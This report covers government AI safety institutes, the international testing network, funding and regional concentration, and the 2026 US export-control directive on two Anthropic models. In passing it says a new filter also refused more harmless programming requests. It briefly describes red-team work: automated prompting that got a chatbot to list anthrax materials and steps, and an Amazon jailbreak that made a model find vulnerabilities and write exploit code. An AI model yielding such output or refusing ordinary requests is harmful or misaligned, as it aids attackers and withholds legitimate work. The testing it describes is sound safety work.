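# Where AI safety institutes and restricted access to frontier models are concentrated, and whose risks they represent

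## What AI safety institutes and restricted-access programmes are, and where they are found

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain set up the first in November 2023. By mid-2026 about a dozen governments, most of them in North America, Europe and East Asia, had an institute or something close to one. The institutes mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and the leading companies are in the United States. The companies, and sometimes the US government, decide who may use a new model before the public does, or instead of the public. A restricted-access programme gives a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations.

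### What an institute does

*The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2025 survey by Kore and Dhawan, lists three jobs for an institute: evaluating AI systems, doing research that improves those evaluations, and passing information between governments, companies and academics. Evaluation takes several forms. The simplest is an automated test of what a model can do across a large set of tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to make a model produce something it is supposed to refuse. An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task, possibly a dangerous one, with a model's help than without it. An agent evaluation tests what a model does when it acts by itself over many steps.

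The British body, called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025, does much of this work. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), The Star's reprint of a May 2026 New York Times article, describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. The chatbot refused, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it eventually listed materials and equipment, with step-by-step instructions. AISI has also tested models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that takes a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster.

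AISI passes such findings to the developer, which can try to fix the weakness. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several weaknesses that AISI found. But Kore and Dhawan stress that institutes do not declare any system safe. They cite researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who argue that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably. A government may therefore learn little about a new version from tests that found no problems in the previous one.

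Some institutes do hardly any testing. Japan's institute lacked the money and staff to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and mostly wrote guides for companies, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening it. The plan also sorts the world's approaches into three groups. Britain and the United States build the ability to test inside government, the EU and France work through law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and researchers to produce usable guidance.

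The existence of an institute is weak evidence that a country can test a frontier model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two in its grading criteria, which count published red-team results, arrangements for assessment before release, and official guidance on method separately. Japan clearly had the guidance in early 2026.

### Testing without the power to regulate

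*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November 2026, contrasts AI safety with car safety. The American road-safety regulator crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. An AI safety institute can run comparable tests on a model if the company gives it access, but it normally has no power to set standards.

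*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, require changes to a model, or block a release it considers unsafe. Japan's institute issues no fines or approvals, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. The American testing body is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to it, Transformer found. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White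 House had not published it.

The exception is the European Union's AI Office, a part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, found it to be the only body in the group with regulatory powers. The Centre argued that the Office was not really a safety institute, since the Commission had added a safety institute's duties to an organisation built around the Act. More than 100 days after its launch, the Office still had no head for its AI safety unit.

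Legal power matters most before a model is released, because the model then runs on computers its developer controls, and outside testers need the developer's permission to access it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls this cooperation entirely discretionary and notes that companies can withdraw it at any time. The leading developers are few and mostly American, and they largely decide which governments get early access to a new model.

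Consent also limits what a tester can examine. According to The Star's article, researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) receive no information about how the top models are trained. AISI itself claims "privileged access to their development approaches". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though companies may discuss their methods while withholding the details of training.

One argument for keeping the arrangement voluntary comes from Kore and Dhawan, who argue that a body that studies models but does not punish their makers can work with developers while keeping its independence. Some companies also told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work. This evidence is anecdotal, but if the pattern holds generally, voluntary access rewards competence. It would also tend to concentrate access, because a company that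 already has one capable government tester gains less from admitting a second, weaker one.

### Four kinds of access

Public use is the widest kind of access. Anyone with an account can question a released model, and anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download. An institute in any country can therefore test a model without an agreement, but only after its release. If the model is available only through the company's own service, the institute must also test it with the public version's safeguards in place.

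Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model before its release, while the developer can still change it or hold it back. Anthropic gave AISI this access to Mythos in April 2026. The company had announced the model but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

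Some restricted access is for defence rather than testing. Under Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in the same month, selected organisations use the Mythos models to find and repair flaws in software. A testing institute learns what a model could do to a country's networks, but that knowledge does not repair the flaws. An organisation with access to the model can start on its own systems without waiting for an institute's report. A government may therefore have a well-informed institute while its hospitals and banks have no access, or the reverse.

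Private evaluators have recently gained closer access to AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. An evaluator inside the company can examine how it works as well as what it releases. However, the company still sets the terms. The Associated Press report, in the longer version published by La Nación, warns that AI companies can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. In the same report, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role is left for government testing if companies hire their own testers.

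### The government bodies

Ten governments belong to the main international grouping, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and first met in San Francisco that November. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) said that every member except Kenya had a dedicated institute in August 2025, but Australia's centre opened only in 2026, according to The Star.

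India and China are not members of the Network, though the same article lists both among the countries that have formed similar institutes. Kore and Dhawan also reported bodies emerging in Brazil, Germany and Israel in 2025. The available funding figures include both annual budgets and one-off grants from different years, so each is given with its date.

| Government and body | Founded | Parent body | Budget | Staff | Known pre-deployment access | Sources |
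|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £66m a year (latest figure) | Over 100 technical staff (latest figure); over 200 in all (September 2025) | Yes, including Mythos in April 2026 | AI Security Institute; Japan's Cabinet Office; The Star |
| US: CAISSI | 2024 | Department of Commerce, through its standards institute, NIST | $10m a year (2026) | About 30 (2024) | Yes, by voluntary agreement | ABC News; Japan's Cabinet Office; Transformer |
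| EU: AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | €46.5m to set up (2024) | Not established | Not established | Centre for Future Generations |
| France: National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | Not established; a separate AI Evaluation Center dates from 2024 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | AI Security Institute; Centre for Future Generations |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and Digital Agency | ¥380m (fiscal 2024 supplement); ¥8.8bn (fiscal 2025 supplement) | 31, some shared with other bodies (April 2026) | Not established; could not yet evaluate models itself (April 2026) | Japan's Cabinet Office |
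| South Korea | By 2025 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | By 2025 | Not established | C$50m over five years (2024 budget) | Not established | Not established | Centre for Future Generations; *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute, built on the Digital Trust Centre | 2022, as the Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$50m to set up the Centre (2022) | Not established | Not established; had red-teamed a frontier model by 2024 | Centre for Future Generations |
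| Australia | 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | The Star |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute in August 2025 | None | None | None | Not established | *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* |
| India (outside the Network) | By May 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | The Star |
| China (outside the Network) | By May 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | The Star |
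| Brazil, Germany, Israel (outside the Network) | Planned or emerging in 2025 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Kore and Dhawan |

### Comparing the budgets

The Associated Press put the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. The ratio is closer to one-ninth, since AISI's £66 million a year is $88 million at the exchange rate in The Star's article. Transformer put the British budget at "almost six times" the American one because it also counted a $10 million loan to the American centre, spread over two years, which raises the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million. The Star's article sets £360 million of British backing beside the American centre's $10 million for the year, but these figures are not comparable, because £360 million would fund AISI for more than five years at its present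 rate.

The American sum is also small by domestic standards. A congressional letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), gives NIST's appropriation as $1.85 billion. That includes $55 million for AI research and measurement, $10 million of which goes to the centre. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reported that the centre had received the same amount in each of the two previous fiscal years. A bill before Congress would double that amount, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million a year, roughly what Britain spends.

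Staff numbers are harder to compare. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times the American centre's staff, which fits a comparison of AISI's roughly 100 technical employees with the American centre's 30. The Japanese Cabinet Office puts AISI's total staff at more than 200, which would make the ratio nearly seven. The American figure dates from 2024, and the centre has lost staff since.

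A larger budget does not by itself secure access to frontier models. Japan's one-off supplementary grant of ¥8.8 billion (about $59 million at the rate its Cabinet Office uses) is almost six times what the American centre receives in a year, though part of it funds research on robot safety. Yet the American centre was testing frontier models on its smaller budget when Japan's institute could not, most likely because the companies are American and have to deal with Washington anyway. Britain lacks that leverage and seems to have gained access through its expertise. It pays its specialists up to £145,000 a year, still far below what AI companies offer, and gives AISI priority use of public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion.

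### Counting the regions

Seven of the Network's ten members are in North America (the United States and Canada), Europe (the United Kingdom, the European Union and France) or East Asia (Japan and South Korea). The other three are Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Latin America, South Asia and the Middle East have no members.

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts eleven members and places two of them, Kenya and Singapore, in the Global South, a loose term for the lower-income and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. AISI and the Japanese Cabinet Office both count ten members. On that count, the Global South share is two in ten, or one in ten if Singapore is excluded because it is among the richest countries in the world. The paper also puts the institutes' average budget at $10 million. The American centre's budget is close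 to that figure, but the British institute's is almost nine times as large.

The figure of seven in ten counts each member as one unit, so France is counted twice, once for itself and once as part of the European Union. Counting countries instead gives 35, made up of the EU's 27 states and the eight members outside it. Of these, 32 are in the three regions, or 91 per cent. Counting only members with their own institute excludes Kenya and gives seven of nine.

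Counting by population gives a similar share. The members in the three regions have about 1,070 million inhabitants and the other three members about 90 million, so the three regions hold 92 per cent of everyone represented. But the whole Network represents only about one person in seven worldwide, and the three regions' share depends heavily on whether India and China belong. Each has more than 1.4 billion people, more than all ten members together. Admitting India would lower the share to about 41 per cent, while admitting China, which is in East Asia, would raise it to about 96 per cent.

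Measured by budget, the institutes are still concentrated in the same regions, but Britain accounts for a larger share. Only Britain, the United States and Canada have recorded budgets that can be expressed per year. Britain's is more than four times the other two combined, even if a Canadian dollar is counted as equal to an American one. Outside the three regions, the only known sum is Singapore's S$50 million from 2022. This comparison lacks budgets for South Korea and Australia, but either would have to be very large to change the result.

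Counting institutes by their access to models gives the smallest number. Only two of the ten, the British and the American, have a well-documented record of testing leading models before release, and none in East Asia does. Only one government body outside the United States tested Mythos. Japan belongs to the Network, leads its work on joint testing and signed a cooperation memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, but in April 2026 its Cabinet Office still listed evaluating frontier models among the institute's future tasks.

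## The international network of safety institutes

The Network is a forum in which government scientists compare their methods. It does not supply models to its members, so joining could not give Japan a frontier model to test. Neither of its founding documents gives a member the right to test anything, and since late 2025 the members have concentrated on the science of measurement.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

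The governments that met in Seoul in May 2024 committed to very little. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the European Union expressed a "shared ambition" to develop a network "among key partners", but did not name them. They said their cooperation might include exchanging tests and sharing information about models' capabilities and risks.

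The network's membership changed before its first meeting. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement, but Kenya became the final member instead. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed this in September 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), which Adan, Guest and Araujo wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

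The San Francisco meeting followed in November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) sets out plans for members to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and inclusion, which meant sharing information and tools with countries "at all levels of development". Each of the four plans contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The testing plan "may include" joint exercises and sharing the results of domestic evaluations, so it does not require members to share their results with each other.

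At the meeting, governments and charities also committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from NIST. The money did not go into a common budget, and South Korea's share, $1.8 million a year for four years, went through its own institute's programme. The Network's first joint test used an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

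### Admission and decisions

Neither the Seoul statement nor the mission statement contains a rule for admitting new members. Before the San Francisco meeting, NIST (2024) expected experts to attend from each member's safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", a phrase broad enough to include a country without an institute. The fact sheet described the ten as "initial members", who were to discuss the details of governance at the meeting. The network does not appear to have published any rules since.

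Adan and colleagues found in 2024 that the Network had no formal procedure for determining eligibility or making decisions, and thought it was more a gathering of organisations than an organisation itself. CSIS described its decision-making as "consensus or opt-in only" by default. Members could therefore stay out of a project, and a majority could not force them to share results.

The Network gained no members in its first 20 months. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute listed the same ten members as the November 2024 mission statement. India was still not a member, although the Network had planned to meet at India's AI summit early that year. There is no public sign that India or any other country applied or was turned away, but the Network has no published procedure for joining, so an unsuccessful approach could easily have stayed private.

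### Who runs the Network

In 2024 the Network had no secretariat. The British and American institutes organised its meetings and passed information between members, with help from other departments of their governments. *Safer together*, an article by the policy organisation The Future Society on the OECD's AI website, compared three possible replacements for this arrangement shortly before the San Francisco meeting.

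| Secretariat | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rotates between members, as in the G7 | Spreads work and influence across regions; each host brings its own expertise | Priorities drift; knowledge is lost at each handover |
| Stays in one country | Stable, with staff and contacts already in place | The host may dominate, and some regions may stay away |
| Sits inside a body such as the UN or OECD | Reaches countries without institutes; members can share costs by size of economy | Slow; may pay less attention to frontier risks; makes it harder for companies to share models |

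Adan and colleagues preferred a mixture of permanent positions for Britain and the United States and one to three rotating positions for other members. CSIS wanted members who contributed more time, money and expertise to have more influence. Britain and the United States would lead under that rule, and CSIS urged Washington to earn its position by committing resources.

The members' choice looks most like a light version of the rotating model. The United States was the first chair, and Britain became Network Coordinator in December 2025. AISI has described the job as one for 2026, which may mean a fixed term. The coordinator's main task was to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance. The announcement gave Britain no authority over the other institutes, and Britain could not have offered them access to models either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance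 Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's access to unreleased models has been under threat.

### A new name and American interests

The Network met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Its members met again that December in San Diego, alongside the large AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed the Network's change of name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new name as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade press reported the removal of "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. Britain and the United States had both already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names that year.

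NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (13 February 2026) states that the American centre's aim in the renamed Network is to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It says the centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, and for international approaches based on the best measurement science.

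Any government pursues its interests in an international body, and CSIS had urged the United States to do so in the Network in 2024, under the previous administration. It argued that the United States should lead because the Network's practices would mostly affect American companies. It also saw value in working alongside the EU's AI Office, which was about to write rules for those companies. The February statement is more useful as evidence of how American influence works. According to NIST, the members' consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts, including its draft guide to automated testing. The Network's first guidance, published in July, built "most notably" on that draft.

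In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* judged the Network more harshly, describing its coordinating role as "increasingly nominal" because, it said, the United States had withdrawn from joint testing commitments. No other source confirms the withdrawal, and the American centre had hosted the San Diego meeting four months earlier. The American centre could have lost interest in joint tests while still wanting to shape the guidance. That would fit the Network's published work since San Diego, which consists of advice on method.

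### What the members agreed on

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight points of consensus that the members published in February 2026. Few researchers would disagree with them. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. Depending on the purpose, they should measure a model either at its best or as people would use it. They should check the quality of their results even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts. They should report each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Finally, tests should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from one place to another.

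The members had not settled what evaluators with limited resources should test first, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. They were also unsure how much to publish when the details of a test could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

The remaining question was whether evaluations should use risk models, which are theories of how what a test measures could lead to real-world harm. It is surprising that a group that began as a network of safety institutes had not settled this. The same members had issued a joint statement in San Francisco on how to assess the risks of advanced AI, but fifteen months later they had not agreed that an evaluation needs to be about a risk at all. Some participants pointed out that many tests, such as public benchmarks, only measure performance. But a government that learns a model's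 score without an explanation of the harm the model might do has little basis for acting on the score.

In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul, beside the ICML machine-learning conference, and several members published their own advice on evaluating AI. France's institute advised evaluators to establish first which decision a test would inform and what result would change it, then to start with light tests and go deeper only if they found something. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should share as much as possible, except for material such as test questions about biological weapons and methods of getting round a model's safeguards. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommended tests that reflect the system's purpose and how real users interact with it. The EU AI Office's safety unit also contributed to the series,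 according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*.

The Network, whose new acronym is NAAIMES, published its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), to coincide with the Seoul meeting. It explains how outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments can run existing automated tests properly. For example, it advises them to avoid benchmarks on which all the best models already score highly, since these no longer separate the models, and to consider whether a model saw the questions during training. If another AI model grades the answers, evaluators should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements. They should also experiment with prompts and settings, because a poor prompt can make a capable model look weak.

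The document does not cover most of the work that makes an institute valuable to its government, including red-teaming, agent evaluations, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and expert assessments of specialised skills. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) confirms that it also leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret a result. The Network's first shared guidance, issued 20 months after the San Francisco meeting, therefore does not cover how to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The Network started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, and because other organisations have already published advice on several of the harder methods. The members plan to turn to agents next.

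### What membership gives

The guidance and Inspect, the testing software that AISI built, are both public, so governments outside the Network can use them. Members also help write the guidance and have regular contact with other institutes' staff. These benefits matter to a new institute, but they do not give it access to a company's systems before a release.

Adan and colleagues advised against giving the Network access to frontier models in 2024, even though it would have let more institutes test them and saved companies from dealing with each institute separately. They worried that technical details could leak through a member with weak security and help others build dangerous systems. They also expected companies to prefer choosing which institutes to work with, particularly because one member, the EU, could regulate them. Unlike the American and British governments, the Network had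 no way to put pressure on a company.

Members have continued to make their own arrangements. In June 2026 South Korea became the fourth country to form an AI security partnership with OpenAI, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). The Canadian and Korean institutes then agreed to exchange information on risks, methods and evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). In October Canada and Britain renewed a similar partnership and agreed to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Canada and Britain send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, according to the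 text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. All three governments already belonged to the Network, and they would have had less need for these agreements if membership had given them enough information.

Even Britain, the network's coordinator, has no protected access to new models. In autumn 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain resolved the matter through its relationship with Washington.

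### Small or wide

The main argument for a small group is that it can get more done. Adan's 2023 post for the research organisation GovAI, *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, set out why rich countries preferred to talk among themselves. A smaller group of governments can agree more quickly. Only a few countries host the leading developers, so an agreement among them may deal with much of the risk. Other countries can adopt the results later, as more than 130 did with a minimum tax on companies that began in the OECD and G20. CSIS added that members without technical expertise would make cooperation harder and might make it less effective. Secrecy also favours a small group, because governments share findings about cyberattacks or weapons more readily with partners they already trust, and companies may refuse to cooperate if test results are shared too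 widely.

Adan nevertheless thought that policymakers underrated the case for a wider group. AI capabilities spread as they become cheaper, so countries that seem marginal now will matter later. A single government that failed to stop the publication of a tool for designing biological weapons could endanger everyone. Countries that help write an agreement are also more likely to keep it, and Adan blamed exclusion for the failure of earlier treaties on investment and counterfeiting. Many poorer countries have faced problems with AI that are less common in rich ones, and have expertise from work such as labelling training data. They will also live with the effects of models built elsewhere, which gives them a moral claim to a say.

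Both 2024 papers proposed compromises. The CSIS paper suggested admitting any country that could show a minimum of expertise, and working with the rest through bodies such as the OECD. The IAPS paper proposed full voting membership for countries with established institutes, associate membership for those just starting, and observer status for companies, universities and others. China, or individual Chinese research centres, could have joined at one of the lower levels. The Network has published no such scheme.

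So far the Network has had the disadvantages of being small without many of the benefits. Members handle sensitive findings in pairs or through intelligence channels. The Network's one guidance document took 20 months and contains nothing unsafe to share with outsiders, so more countries could have helped write it at little risk. The meetings may have produced trust and private exchanges more valuable than anything published, but the public work gives little reason to limit the group to ten members.

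Other groups have grown around the Network, so countries that want a seat in an international AI body now have alternatives to it. Adan warned in 2023 that China would gain influence if Western countries left others out. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Ethiopia, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. That is nearly three times the Network's membership. Ethiopia's government gave its interest in digital transformation and technology cooperation as the reason for joining, so the signing does not show that exclusion from the Network drove countries to join.

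*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) suggests linking the institutes to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 researchers from different regions and a mandate from all 193 member states. This would give more countries a say in what to measure without each having to build an institute. It would not widen access to unreleased models, which the panel does not control either.

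Some of the Network's members want to go further. In September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the EU called for mandatory testing before release and for countries in every region to have "trusted evaluation", according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations*. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and verify that states and companies follow them. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU signed. The United States did not, nor did Britain, which coordinates the Network. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain's absence noticeable.

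## How the US government controls foreign access to American models

American companies choose who gets early access to their models, but in June 2026 the US government intervened twice. The Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, and the White House asked OpenAI to launch a model only to customers the government had approved. By August the administration had written a standing procedure for such cases but did not publish it.

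### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide", or to any foreign person wherever that person was, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

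Export controls require companies to get government permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the American system for items with both civilian and military uses. It normally writes rules that apply to everyone, but it can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the Anthropic directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

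These controls also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, because the person could take the knowledge there. A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. The directive therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

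Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Users do not state their nationality when they open an account, and they can disguise their location with a virtual private network, as the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes. Many also reach the model through other companies' software, so Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees too. A mistake could have led to punishment, since Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

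### The evidence behind it

Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, and had used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate Fable's risks out of hostility. Lutnick wrote that the models could reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable.

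Anthropic disputed nearly all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow and said the flaws it had seen were minor, already known, and ones that other public models could also find. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. It also argued that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop almost every new release.

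Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. Several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had much to gain from this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it. If the result is correct, a foreign intelligence service could still get everything the reported jailbreak offered from other models, despite the directive.

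The government had a better argument, which was that a larger breach might follow. Fable is Mythos with safeguards, and Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Someone who broke through the safeguards completely could use those abilities. But a small breach is weak evidence that a larger one is possible, because every developer's safeguards have small breaches.

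A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also tested Fable before its release and approved it. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, later examined both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's technical opinion and Lutnick's decision are hard to reconcile unless the department applied a much stricter standard than its testers or wanted to force a slow company to act.

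### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about military intelligence use. But the firm found no precedent for using the second provision to restrict every foreign person, including citizens of countries such as Canada.

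The harder legal problem is that Anthropic sends users only the model's answers to their prompts, while its weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members thought the bureau lacked the power to control it.

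Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might defend itself. It might argue that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a foreign company can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The essay disputes this because export rules let companies share a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The mere possibility of extracting something valuable has therefore not been enough to count as a release.

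Rozenshtein raised another theory, that the model's answers are themselves the export. An answer that helps someone develop a controlled cyberweapon might count as controlled technology. This theory fits the government's actual worry better, but while it would support controlling dangerous answers, it isn't clear that it would support controlling the whole model.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The department lifted it a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), House members told Lutnick that the directive appeared to be a significant new use of export law. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the directive and that the law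 did not require them to. One department can therefore cut off foreign users of an American model in an afternoon, on a legal theory that might not survive a trial.

### How access returned

Lutnick loosened the directive on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

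The new terms based access on a user's employer instead of their nationality. An Indian engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos, while an Indian hospital could not. This is more practical, since a company knows which organisations it serves, and probably more secure, since an approved employer can monitor its own staff. But it left every organisation outside the United States with less access than the foreign employees of approved organisations.

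Fable stayed offline for another four days. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests.

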